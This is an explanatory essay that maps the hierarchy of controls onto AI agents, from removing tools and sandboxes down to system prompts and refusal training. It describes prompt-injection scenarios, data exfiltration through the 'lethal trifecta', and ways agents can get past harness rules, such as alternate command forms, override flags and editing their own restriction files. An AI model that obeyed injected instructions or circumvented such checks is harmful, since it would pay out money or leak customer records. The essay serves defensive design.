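# The Hierarchy of Controls for AI Agents: Engineered Constraints Versus Trained Behavior

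## The hierarchy of controls and the parts of an AI agent

The hierarchy of controls ranks protective measures in occupational safety. Measures that remove a danger come first, then barriers, and finally rules, training and protective clothing. Safety professionals developed it for hazards such as dusty air and unguarded machines. With some adjustment, it can also be used for AI agents, which are language models that ordinary software connects to tools so that they can send emails, run code or move money. The builder of an agent faces a similar choice between removing a dangerous ability, restricting it, and relying on the model to use it well.

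### Hazard, risk and control

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. The 2025 draft of the ISO standard *Safety of machinery* defines it almost the same way, and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A saw blade is a hazard even in an empty room, but the risk depends on how often a hand comes near it and how bad the cut would be.

Standards differ on what counts as harm. ISO's draft covers only injury and damage to health, while the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) also counts damage to equipment, property and the environment. The wider definition suits agents better, since an agent can lose money, delete files or leak private records without physically hurting anyone. For an agent, the hazard is usually the ability to act on something of value. For example, a refund function poses little danger when connected to an empty test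 account, but it can cause harm when connected to a company's bank account.

A control is any measure that makes harm from a hazard less likely or less severe.

### The five levels

The best-known version of the ranking is the five-level *Hierarchy of Controls* from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research institute for workplace safety.

Elimination removes the hazard altogether. *Identifying Hazard Control Options (2025)*, a worksheet for employers, gives the example of doing a job at ground level instead of at a height, which removes the risk of falling from that height. Sometimes the task itself can be eliminated. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* describes a worker who takes a sample when nobody has asked whether it is needed.

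Substitution replaces a hazard with something less dangerous that does a similar job. For example, a printer can switch from solvent-based inks to plant-based ones. Substitutes can bring their own hazards, so NIOSH warns employers to compare the new risks with the old. Industry once replaced petroleum naphtha with carbon tetrachloride, which was considered safer but turned out to be toxic. By 1985, some of the replacements for carbon tetrachloride were also suspected of being hazardous, according to *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, an Office of Technology Assessment report to the US Congress.

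Engineering controls leave the hazard in place and put a barrier between it and people. For example, an interlocking guard stops a machine when someone opens the guard and keeps the machine from running until the guard is shut. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, need little action from the user, do not get in the way of the work, and prevent users from modifying or interfering with them.

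Administrative controls change how people work. An employer might rotate staff through a noisy job so that no one does it all day. Training, rest breaks and restricted areas are also administrative controls.

Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator or a hard hat, is the last level. The hazard still reaches the worker, but the equipment reduces the harm it causes.

A training chart, also titled *Hierarchy of Controls*, sorts the levels by what each requires. The upper levels require a physical change to the workplace. Administrative controls require a worker or employer to do something, and protective equipment requires workers to wear something.

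### Why the order runs this way

NIOSH orders the levels this way because the top three reduce exposure without much human interaction, while the bottom two take significant and continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. For example, a guardrail still protects a worker who is too tired at the end of a night shift to remember the rule about keeping back from the edge.

The Office of Technology Assessment adds a point about measurement. An employer can put a meter on a ventilation system and find out how much protection it gives, and the answer holds for everyone in the room. It is much harder to check how each worker cleans, fits and wears a respirator. People also tend to be on their best behavior when someone is watching, so what an inspector sees may not be what happens on other days. (Field measurements of protective equipment bear this out to some extent: it tends to do worse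 at work than in the laboratory.)

The Department of Defense makes the same distinction in its scale of accident probabilities. The lowest level, "Eliminated", is for hazards that are no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level, and at best can make an accident improbable. The department also advises against relying on them alone where an accident could cause death, permanent disability or a loss of $1 million or more.

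Barriers can still fail. A ventilation system stops protecting workers when its fan stops, as the Office of Technology Assessment points out, and they then need respirators. Safety professionals therefore combine levels. The training version of NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives the example of staff who prepare chemotherapy drugs under a ventilated hood and also wear protective equipment. Starting near the source of the hazard also leaves room for a backup closer to the worker, while an employer who starts with respirators has no such backup left.

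The ranking is therefore the order in which to try controls. In its rules on toxic substances, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator, has allowed respirators against airborne contaminants in four situations: while the employer installs other controls, where other controls are not feasible, where they do not reduce exposure enough, and in emergencies. Employers must install engineering controls first, even if these cannot reduce exposure to the legal limit, because they reduce what a worker breathes when a respirator leaks.

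According to NIOSH, elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process, but the simplest and cheapest to adopt while the process is still being designed. A 1984 NIOSH workshop report identified the design stage as the best time to remove hazards, and the institute's later program on the subject is called Prevention through Design. Engineering controls tend to cost more at the start than rules or protective equipment, but less to run.

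### Where the ranking came from

Accounts of the hierarchy's origin usually start with the National Safety Council, an American safety organization. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* dates the Council's version to 1950 and credits Prevention through Design, which NIOSH launched in 2007, with bringing the present five steps into focus. It cites no source for the 1950 date and wrongly describes NIOSH as a branch of OSHA, so the date is best treated as approximate.

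The Office of Technology Assessment found the idea in the commentary to a 1938 American standard on protective equipment, which recommended drawing off the dust from granite cutting rather than protecting the cutter from dusty air. By 1969, a national standard on respirators included a paragraph stating the preference for engineering controls, and OSHA copied that paragraph word for word into its first rules in 1971. When OSHA opened a review of the policy in 1983, employers asked for the freedom to choose respirators instead, largely because of cost, and labor unions strongly objected to any change.

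The steps have varied too. The National Safety Council's *Accident Prevention Manual*, as quoted in the 1985 report, lists four: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it at its source, train people, and prescribe protective equipment. OSHA's noise rule ranks administrative and engineering controls equally.

Machine safety, a neighboring field, uses a similar ordering. Under the current edition of ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), designers first make the machine inherently safe, then add safeguards such as guards, and only then rely on information for the user. An earlier edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), explains that properties of the machine itself are likely to go on working, whereas safeguards may fail or people may defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO's catalogue shows that voting has closed on a replacement draft, and the draft's 2025 text adds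 a reference to artificial intelligence whose behavior changes by itself.

The US military has had a system-safety standard since at least 1977, the year of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A*. A later edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, put design for minimum risk first, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. The May 2012 edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, has five steps. It separates designs that eliminate a hazard from design changes that only reduce it, and it groups signs, procedures, training and protective equipment in the last step.

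### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot send an email or open a file by itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, which engineers call the context, and reads the model's output. If the output contains a request for an action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

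A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model outputs a request for it. The developer gives the model each tool's name, purpose and required inputs.

Two things shape what the model requests: the system prompt and trained behavior. The system prompt contains the standing instructions of the operator (the business that deploys the agent), and the model receives it as text at the start of the context. Trained behavior is what the model tends to do or refuse because of its training. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers over a great many examples until it usually follows instructions and usually declines to help with, for example, fraud. No code guarantees these tendencies.

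The example from here on is a customer-support agent for an online shop. It has three tools, which read customer emails, query a customer database and issue refunds. When the model finishes a case, the harness emails its final answer to the customer. The hazards are that the agent can pay out the shop's money and can put one customer's records into a reply to another.

Because anyone can write to the shop, an attacker can try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it treats them as commands. An attacker might write an ordinary complaint and add, in white text on a white background, that the support system must now refund every order on the account. A human clerk would not see that sentence, and would probably not obey it if she did. The model receives the email and the system prompt as one stretch of text, and only its training helps it distinguish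 the shop's instructions from a stranger's. A customer who falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken is not using prompt injection, because he is deceiving the agent about the facts, as he might deceive a clerk, and not giving it orders.

### One tool call, from text to effect

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The refund takes six steps, and a control can be placed at each.

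1. The harness assembles the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the email. The developer has already decided which tools exist, and the operator has put the shop's refund rules into the system prompt. The harness can also scan the email for hidden instructions before the model receives it.
2. The model asks for the order record, receives it, and then produces a line such as `issue_refund(order="48213", amount=40.00)`. No money has moved, because the line is only text. Trained behavior does its work here, in whether the model produces that line, a different amount or a refusal.
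3. The harness recognizes the line as a tool call. Before running it, the harness can compare the amount with a fixed limit, pass the call to a policy engine (software that checks each proposed action against written rules), or hold it until an employee approves.
4. The harness runs the refund function. That code may run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks it can reach. It also presents a credential, a kind of digital key, and the shop can issue a key that opens very little.
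5. The payment service receives the request and sends the $40. It is a separate system and can enforce rules of its own, for example that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. If it holds payments for a day before releasing them, an employee who reads the logs still has time to cancel one.
6. The result goes back into the context and the model writes its reply. The harness can remove card numbers from database results before the model receives them, and it can check the reply before sending it.

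The system prompt and the model's training affect what line of text the model writes. The checks in steps 3 to 5 run after the line is written, and they work the same way whether the model wrote it for a good reason, by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Removing a tool has a similar effect. If the shop never connects a refund function, any attempt to call one returns an error message.

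The table gives one control for the support agent at each of the first four levels.

| Level | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Take the refund tool away; employees issue all refunds | The agent can still reveal customer records |
| Substitution | Replace the live database with a read-only copy that has no card numbers | The agent can still reveal names and orders |
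| Engineering control | Code in the harness rejects any refund above $50 | The agent can issue many wrongful refunds of $50 or less |
| Administrative control | The system prompt tells the model to refund only orders that the database lists as delivered | The agent can issue any refund if the model does not follow the rule |

The fifth level, protective equipment, has no obvious counterpart. It is worn by the person exposed to the hazard, who here is a customer or the shop's owner, and neither takes part in the tool call. A bank alert that warns the owner of unusual payments may be the closest equivalent. A factory worker has a personal reason to follow a safety rule because he is often the one hurt if he breaks it, whereas other people bear the loss when a model breaks a rule.

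The level of a control also depends on where the developer puts it. The $50 limit in the table is an engineering control because code in the harness enforces it. If the developer wrote the same limit in the system prompt instead, it would be an administrative control, and an injected instruction could cause the model to ignore it.

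## How to tell an engineered constraint from a behavior

In a factory, the hierarchy of controls protects workers from machines. An AI agent is both the worker who must follow the shop's refund rules and the machine that can pay out the shop's money, which makes it harder to see where a barrier should go.

As a junior developer, the programmer Hillel Wayne had two command windows open, one for testing on his own computer and one connected to his company's live database, and he ran the wrong query in the live one. *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)* uses the accident to translate the hierarchy into software terms. Wayne warns that safety professionals meant it to protect people from machines, whereas he needed to protect a machine from a person.

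A further difficulty with agents is that a coding agent with a tool for editing files may be able to rewrite the file that contains its own restrictions, whereas a press operator can wedge a guard open but can't redesign it.

### The dependence test

Most controls can be classified by asking what would happen if the model output the most harmful tool call it could. If the control would still stop the call or limit the damage, it is an engineering control or better. Otherwise it is administrative, because it relies on the model's usual behavior.

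The manual for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes between engineered constraints and behavior. Users can write standing instructions in a file that the model receives at the start of every session. Anthropic warns that the model treats these instructions as context and may not follow them strictly, especially if they are vague or contradict each other. To block an action whatever the model outputs, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes more generally between what an agent tends to do and what its environment allows.

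For agents that operate laboratory instruments, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly advises developers to build physical safety limits into the tools rather than rely on the agent to stay within them, so that a mistaken call cannot damage equipment.

The support agent's other hazard, sending one customer's records to another, illustrates the test. The operator could write in the system prompt that the agent must show customers only their own orders. Or the query tool could restrict every search to the customer who wrote the email, so that the database never returns anyone else's records. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommend restricting the query. The harness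 has to take the customer number from the customer's verified account, because if the model fills it in, the restriction depends on the model again.

Testing one harmful call isn't enough. Microsoft, which runs an agent that investigates faults in cloud services, also asks when it reviews a design whether the agent can inspect, change or bypass the machinery that restricts it, and whether the agent can get the same result through another tool. A control fails the test if the agent can do either.

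Claude Code's permission rules are ordinary code, but they can depend partly on how the model words its commands. For example, a user can tell the harness to refuse any command that begins with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. The rule does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form of a command the model usually produces and is not a security boundary.

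### Wayne's tests

Wayne applies the five levels to his database accident. Eliminating the live database was not practical, so he treats elimination mainly as a prompt to ask whether a dangerous thing is necessary. For substitution, he suggests giving the developer a read-only copy, where a delete command does nothing, or a database that only adds entries, so that a deletion is itself an entry that a later one can reverse. His engineering controls include automatic logouts and permissions that forbid dropping the database. His administrative controls include training videos and a policy that junior developers stay off live systems.

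He gives two ways to distinguish an engineering control from the levels next to it. It takes effort to break, whereas an administrative control takes effort to follow, and it can fail, unlike a substitution.

The effort test works less well for models than for people, who skip steps when they are tired or rushed. Wayne's example of a strong control is a confirmation box that makes the developer type the full name of the database. Someone who types `local` all day will type it again out of habit, and the box will block the command. A model can produce the word `production` as easily as any other, so if the agent fills in the box, the control fails the dependence test. Wayne admits he had a long discussion about whether the box was an engineering or an administrative control even for human developers.

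The two tests also classify refusal training differently. An attacker may have to work hard to get around it, and the model follows it without effort, so it looks like an engineering control under the effort test. It is an administrative control under the dependence test because nothing stops a harmful call once the model has produced it.

Wayne's best example of moving a control up the hierarchy comes from a previous job, where releasing new software was safest outside busy hours. His team first made this a rule, then added a line to the release program that checked the time and stopped with an error during busy periods. According to a footnote, the program also had a `--force` option to skip the check. A person has to think for a moment before adding that option, but an agent that can add it is again restrained only by a rule. The shop could make the same mistake with its $50 refund limit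 if the refund function pays any amount when a field such as `manager_approved=true` is present. If the model fills in that field, the limit in the code is no stronger than a limit in the prompt.

Wayne's failure test can usually separate substitutions from engineering controls, which the dependence test cannot do because both hold whatever the model outputs. If the support agent queries a copy of the database without card numbers, it cannot reveal a card number from that copy. If it queries the live database and a filter removes the card numbers from each result, the filter may miss one in an unusual format. Wayne calls his test imperfect, and the copy is not completely safe either, because whoever sets it up could include the wrong column.

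Another programmer, Schwab, has a simpler rule for teams reviewing a failure. Anything that engineers must read, enforce in code review or cover in training is an administrative control. If we apply his rule to agents, every line of the system prompt is an administrative control, since a prompt has no effect unless the model processes it and acts on it.

### Inside or outside the model

People often call both kinds of control "guardrails". dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) points out that a guardrail on a cliff edge is a solid barrier, while an AI guardrail may be a sternly worded instruction or a second AI that checks the first. The word may therefore lead users to believe that something cannot happen when it is only unlikely, and nobody knows how unlikely.

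McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, address the same problem in a white paper on AI guardrails. The university's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), raises the questions of whether the word "guardrails" is too simple and whether safety engineering can supply more specific controls. The York hierarchy puts extrinsic controls, which are outside the model, before intrinsic controls, which are part of it. For the support agent, the $50 limit in the harness is extrinsic and refusal training is intrinsic.

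This order fits a wider argument about whether to assess the safety of a model alone or of the system in which it is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, write that safety engineers traditionally judge a system in the setting where people will use it, so a self-driving car's safety depends on the road layout, speed limit and weather. Work on large language models, they write, usually considers the model apart from any particular use, for example by asking whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, criticize a shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and argue for the reverse. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, likewise objects to treating AI as a whole system when it is one component of a system.

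The York distinction and the dependence test usually give the same answer, but they classify controls by different criteria. A second model that approves each refund is outside the first model, but it still works by trained behavior. If a model never learned something, that gap is inside the model, but no decision by the model can fill it. The York distinction is more useful for working out who can install a control, since a shop that rents a model can put limits around it but usually can't retrain it. The dependence test is better for predicting what happens when the model goes wrong.

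### Approvals by people and by other models

Suppose the harness holds every refund above $50 until an employee clicks "Approve". The hold is an engineering control, because nothing the model outputs will make the harness skip it. The employee's click is still a behavior, even though it isn't the model's.

A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions separates what an agent can touch from when it must ask for approval. The distinction matters because people get used to approving requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. If the dialog shows the employee only the model's own summary of the refund, the model can influence the decision, so the dialog should display the order number and amount from the call itself.

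Checks done by people are also hard to classify in hospitals. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, sorted 42 safety measures from four British hospitals into NIOSH's levels. They counted prescribing software as an engineering control because it would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. A pharmacist who checked medicines on the ward counted as an administrative control. Both measures depend on a pharmacist's judgment, but only the software makes it impossible to skip the check. Two of the researchers, working separately, agreed on 36 of the 42 measures and settled the rest by discussion.

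The shop could also replace the employee with a second model. Large refunds would still pause for approval, and the first model couldn't send one by itself, so the control passes the dependence test for that model. It fails the test for the second model, because a refund goes through whenever that model wrongly approves it. An injected instruction that misled the first model might also mislead the second if it reads the same email.

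Anthropic groups such checking models with prompts and training, and reports that its own checking model catches roughly 83% of the actions in which Claude Code oversteps its task. Microsoft is building an independent guard that will score each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. In its design principles, Microsoft still prefers fixed checks to a model's judgment wherever a fixed check is enough.

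### Refusal training and missing knowledge

Refusal training is the hardest case to classify. From the shop's side, it looks like substitution, because the shop does no training itself. It chooses a model that rarely helps with fraud over one that often would, much as a printer chooses plant-based ink over solvent-based ink. The training itself resembles teaching a clerk to decline fraudulent requests, which would make it an administrative control.

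Refusal training is best classed as an administrative control, not a substitution. Plant-based ink is safer because its ingredients are different, but a model with refusal training usually still has the ability to do the harmful thing and only tends not to use it. Repeated attempts can overcome that tendency. Anthropic reports that, in a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but about 5–6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Using a smaller model that could not carry out the fraud at all would be a substitution.

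Refusal training can still be useful under that classification. Liberati and colleagues object to hierarchies that treat training as one weak category, because it ranges from lectures to realistic group simulations, and some programs work well. The same caution applies to model training. A control's level in the hierarchy shows what it depends on, but the developer still has to measure how often the control fails.

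A control inside the model can count as elimination if the dangerous knowledge is missing from the model altogether. Suppose a developer leaves all documents on making nerve agents out of the training data. If the filtering works and the model cannot piece the method together from other material, no prompt can extract it. Elimination also depends on the agent's tools, since a web search could retrieve the missing documents. By contrast, training a model to withhold what it has already learned only adds another refusal.

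### Backups and protective equipment

Backups do not fit any level of the hierarchy because it is about preventing injury and they help only afterward, so Wayne leaves them out. They still count as controls in the broad sense, and the dependence test separates good ones from bad ones. An agent that can delete the database may also be able to delete a backup stored beside it, so Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend unchangeable backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Even a perfect backup restores only data, so it cannot retrieve $40 from a stranger's bank account or make someone forget a customer's address.

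Wayne also had trouble finding a software equivalent of protective equipment. A hard hat is a separate object between a worker and a hazard, but anything placed between a person and a program is usually more software, so it looks like an engineering control. The closest match he found was a red background for windows connected to live systems. Schwab suggests that automated monitoring is partly protective equipment and partly administrative, because an alarm helps only if someone responds to it. Some healthcare researchers drop the level. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* uses three tiers: elimination or substitution, design controls, and administrative controls. A hierarchy for agents can also leave out protective equipment with little loss.

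### What each control depends on

Two engineering controls can depend on different software. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, permission rules run inside the Claude Code program, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox. A fault in Claude Code could therefore disable the permission rules and leave the sandbox working. However, the sandbox covers the commands the agent runs but not its built-in tool for reading files.

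The table classifies the main examples. Where a control combines a fixed pause with someone's judgment, it lists both levels.

| Control | Level | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No refund tool | Elimination | No other tool can reach the payment service |
| Dangerous documents left out of the training data | Elimination | Thorough filtering, and no tool that can fetch the documents |
| Read-only copy of the database without card numbers | Substitution | Whoever sets up the copy leaves out the right columns |
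| Sandbox | Engineering control | The operating system, and settings the agent cannot change |
| Harness rule that blocks certain commands | Engineering control, if it catches every form of the command | The harness, and the wording of the rule |
| $50 refund limit in code | Engineering control | Correct code that the agent cannot edit or override |
| Employee approves large refunds | Engineering control (the pause) and administrative control (the decision) | The harness, and the employee's attention |
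| Second model approves large refunds | Engineering control (the pause) and administrative control (the decision) | The harness, and the second model's trained behavior |
| Refusal training | Administrative control | The model's trained behavior, including under repeated attack |
| $50 refund limit in the system prompt | Administrative control | The model following the instruction |
| Backups | None, because they aid recovery | Storage the agent cannot reach, and harm that restored data can undo |

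## Elimination and substitution: removing tools, data and abilities

If a shop's agent has no refund tool, no email from an attacker can make it pay out money, but it also cannot refund a customer whose kettle arrived cracked. Removing a hazard usually removes some useful work too, so the developer needs to know which tasks the agent will no longer be able to do.

### Removing and replacing parts of an agent

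Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access the job requires. An agent that only answers questions about deliveries doesn't need a refund tool or payment details, even if they would be easy to connect and might be useful later.

The developer should remove a tool by deleting its code from the harness. If she deletes only the description that the model receives, the harness may still run a call to the tool if the model produces one. Revoking the agent's credential for the payment service goes further, because no other code the agent runs can use that credential either. OpenAI's security guidance for businesses recommends access limits that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, and revoking a credential meets that standard. The developer can also disconnect a data source or a network connection. The shop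 can also decide not to deploy the agent, which eliminates all of its hazards along with its benefits.

Substitution keeps more of the benefits than elimination does. Suppose an early version of the support agent looks up parcels through a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. A function that takes an order number and returns the delivery status does the same job and can't delete files. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live records. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a user's folder in three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting.

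The table applies these changes to the support agent.

| Change | Level | Tasks the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the refund tool, or revoke its credential | Elimination | Settle a refund without an employee |
| Disconnect the customer database | Elimination | Answer "Where is my order?" |
| Cut the connection that sends email | Elimination | Reply to customers |
| Do not deploy the agent | Elimination | Everything |
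| Replace a shell with a delivery-status function | Substitution | Look up anything the developer did not foresee |
| Replace the live database with a nightly read-only copy | Substitution | Correct an address, or see an order placed today |
| Write drafts instead of sending replies | Substitution | Answer at night, when no employee is on duty |
| Replace the payment service with a simulated one | Substitution | Pay anyone, so this is useful only for testing |
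| Use a weaker model | Substitution | Handle complicated complaints |

Letting the agent draft messages but not send them is a weaker substitute than giving it a read-only copy of the records. An employee who presses "Send" without reading the draft will pass on whatever it contains. The read-only copy protects the live records without relying on anyone to check the agent's work.

### Forbidding combinations

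Some abilities are dangerous mainly in combination. Reading strangers' emails does little harm if the agent can do nothing afterwards, and a database is fairly safe from prompt injection if no stranger's text reaches the model. A developer can therefore remove one ability and keep the rest.

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the combination that allows an attacker to steal data. Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three abilities:

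- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it fetch the data and send it to him. Simon Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

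External communication is harder to remove than it sounds, because an agent can pass on data by requesting a web address that contains it, loading an image from such an address, or giving the user a link to click. One tool may also supply all three abilities. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that could read public comments from anyone, open private projects, and publish the results.

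Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can "process untrustworthy inputs";
- [B] it can have "access to sensitive systems or private data";
- [C] it can "change state or communicate externally".

If a task needs all three and cannot be split by starting a new session with an empty context, the agent must not work autonomously. It needs at least supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

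The support agent as first described breaks both rules. It reads emails from anyone [A], can query every customer's records [B], and sends replies and refunds [C]. An attacker could email a complaint with a hidden instruction to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply.

The shop can comply with the Rule of Two by dropping any one property:

- **Without [C]**, the agent reads emails and queries the database, but it only drafts replies and proposes refunds for an employee to carry out.
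- **Without [B]**, it answers general questions about opening hours and return policies by itself. It has no customer records and no refund tool, since a payment service is a sensitive system.
- **Without [A]**, customers choose an order and a reason from fixed menus, and the agent can issue refunds by itself. The developer must also keep out free text stored in the database, such as delivery notes, because strangers wrote it. At that point, ordinary software could probably do the job.

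The two rules lead to different conclusions if the shop removes the database but keeps the refund tool. The agent then has no private data for an attacker to steal, so the lethal trifecta is gone, but a hidden instruction can still make the agent pay out money. The Rule of Two forbids this setup unless someone supervises the agent.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent can browse the internet and then access internal systems if the harness first cuts off its outside communication. The cutoff must be permanent because any instruction the agent picked up while browsing is still in its context.

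One criticism is that the rule is presented as safer than it is. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the accompanying diagram labeled every pair of properties "Safe". In the text, however, Meta says that the rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, spam or excessive privileges. The support agent without [B], for example, could still send a thousand customers a false promise of free delivery. Meta also says that a compliant design can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

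Another objection, from Evoke Security (2025), is that the rule limits what agents can do and that human approval shifts the burden to users, who are known to handle it badly. Ross McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that companies' existing agents often combine all three of Willison's abilities. Meta accepts that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background work where stopping for approval is disruptive, and is researching whether other AI systems could supervise instead.

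The Rule of Two also mixes levels of the hierarchy. Meta's example of a travel assistant satisfies the rule partly by asking the user to confirm each booking. The assistant can still make bookings, so the protection depends on the user's attention. Disconnecting the booking system would be elimination. Two designs can therefore both satisfy the rule but give very different protection.

### Lockdown Mode

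OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a setting that removes tools from a finished product. Lockdown Mode launched on February 13, 2026 for ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI designed it for a small group with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and said most users did not need it. On June 4, the company began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

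OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that turns off Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself. The setting also stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and stops code written in its Canvas editor from using the network. ChatGPT may no longer display images in ordinary replies. Web browsing continues, but only on stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This last change is a substitution, and it means search results may be missing or out of date.

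Lockdown Mode targets the last step of data theft by limiting the ways data can be sent out. A hidden instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer. Memory, file uploads and image generation stay on, and the setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Connected apps are the largest remaining gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and actions that change something in an app when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. An agent can read sensitive data in a file without publishing it, but posting a comment can leak the data if an attacker can read the comment. OpenAI advises against allowing actions like posting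 comments, even in trusted apps, unless the administrator can confirm that outsiders will not see the result.

A person with a personal account can also switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. The setting therefore depends on the user leaving it on, though not on the model's behavior. The "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI introduced on the same day are administrative controls, since they warn users about a feature without disabling it.

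### Removing knowledge from the model

Developers can also apply elimination to the model itself by leaving dangerous documents out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons.

Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two listed keywords, such as "pathogen". A small classifier then selects which flagged documents to remove. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training set. Running the two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

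To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse on the remaining questions than an unfiltered model, and showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

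They then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of documents. This matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards tested for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training documents to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The biology test and its documents cost more than $200,000, according to the test's creators.

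The protection largely disappears when someone supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models each question with the abstract that contained its answer. Filtered models then performed well, as they might if a search tool had found the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

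This limit may matter less for a model that only answers questions, because a person with the same search tool could find the abstract himself. An agent that can search, combine what it finds and act on it gives him more help. O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for the limit, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and connect a database of it only for trusted users. Access would then depend on a credential, which is easier to revoke than knowledge is to remove from a trained model.

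Filtering also removes harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The paper's alternative concentrates knowledge of a chosen subject in a small set of parameters during training, then sets those parameters to zero. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same level of general knowledge, although training on general knowledge was about 6% slower.

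Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, but today's leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

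Filtering suits narrow, specialized knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does not work for general tendencies such as producing abusive text, which require no precise facts. It would not help the shop either, since misusing a refund tool takes only ordinary knowledge. The shop also could not do the filtering, because it only rents its model and filtering requires access to the training process (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

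### Withholding a model

A developer can also withhold a whole model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much harm with the access it had to justify a general release. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. About 150 organizations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

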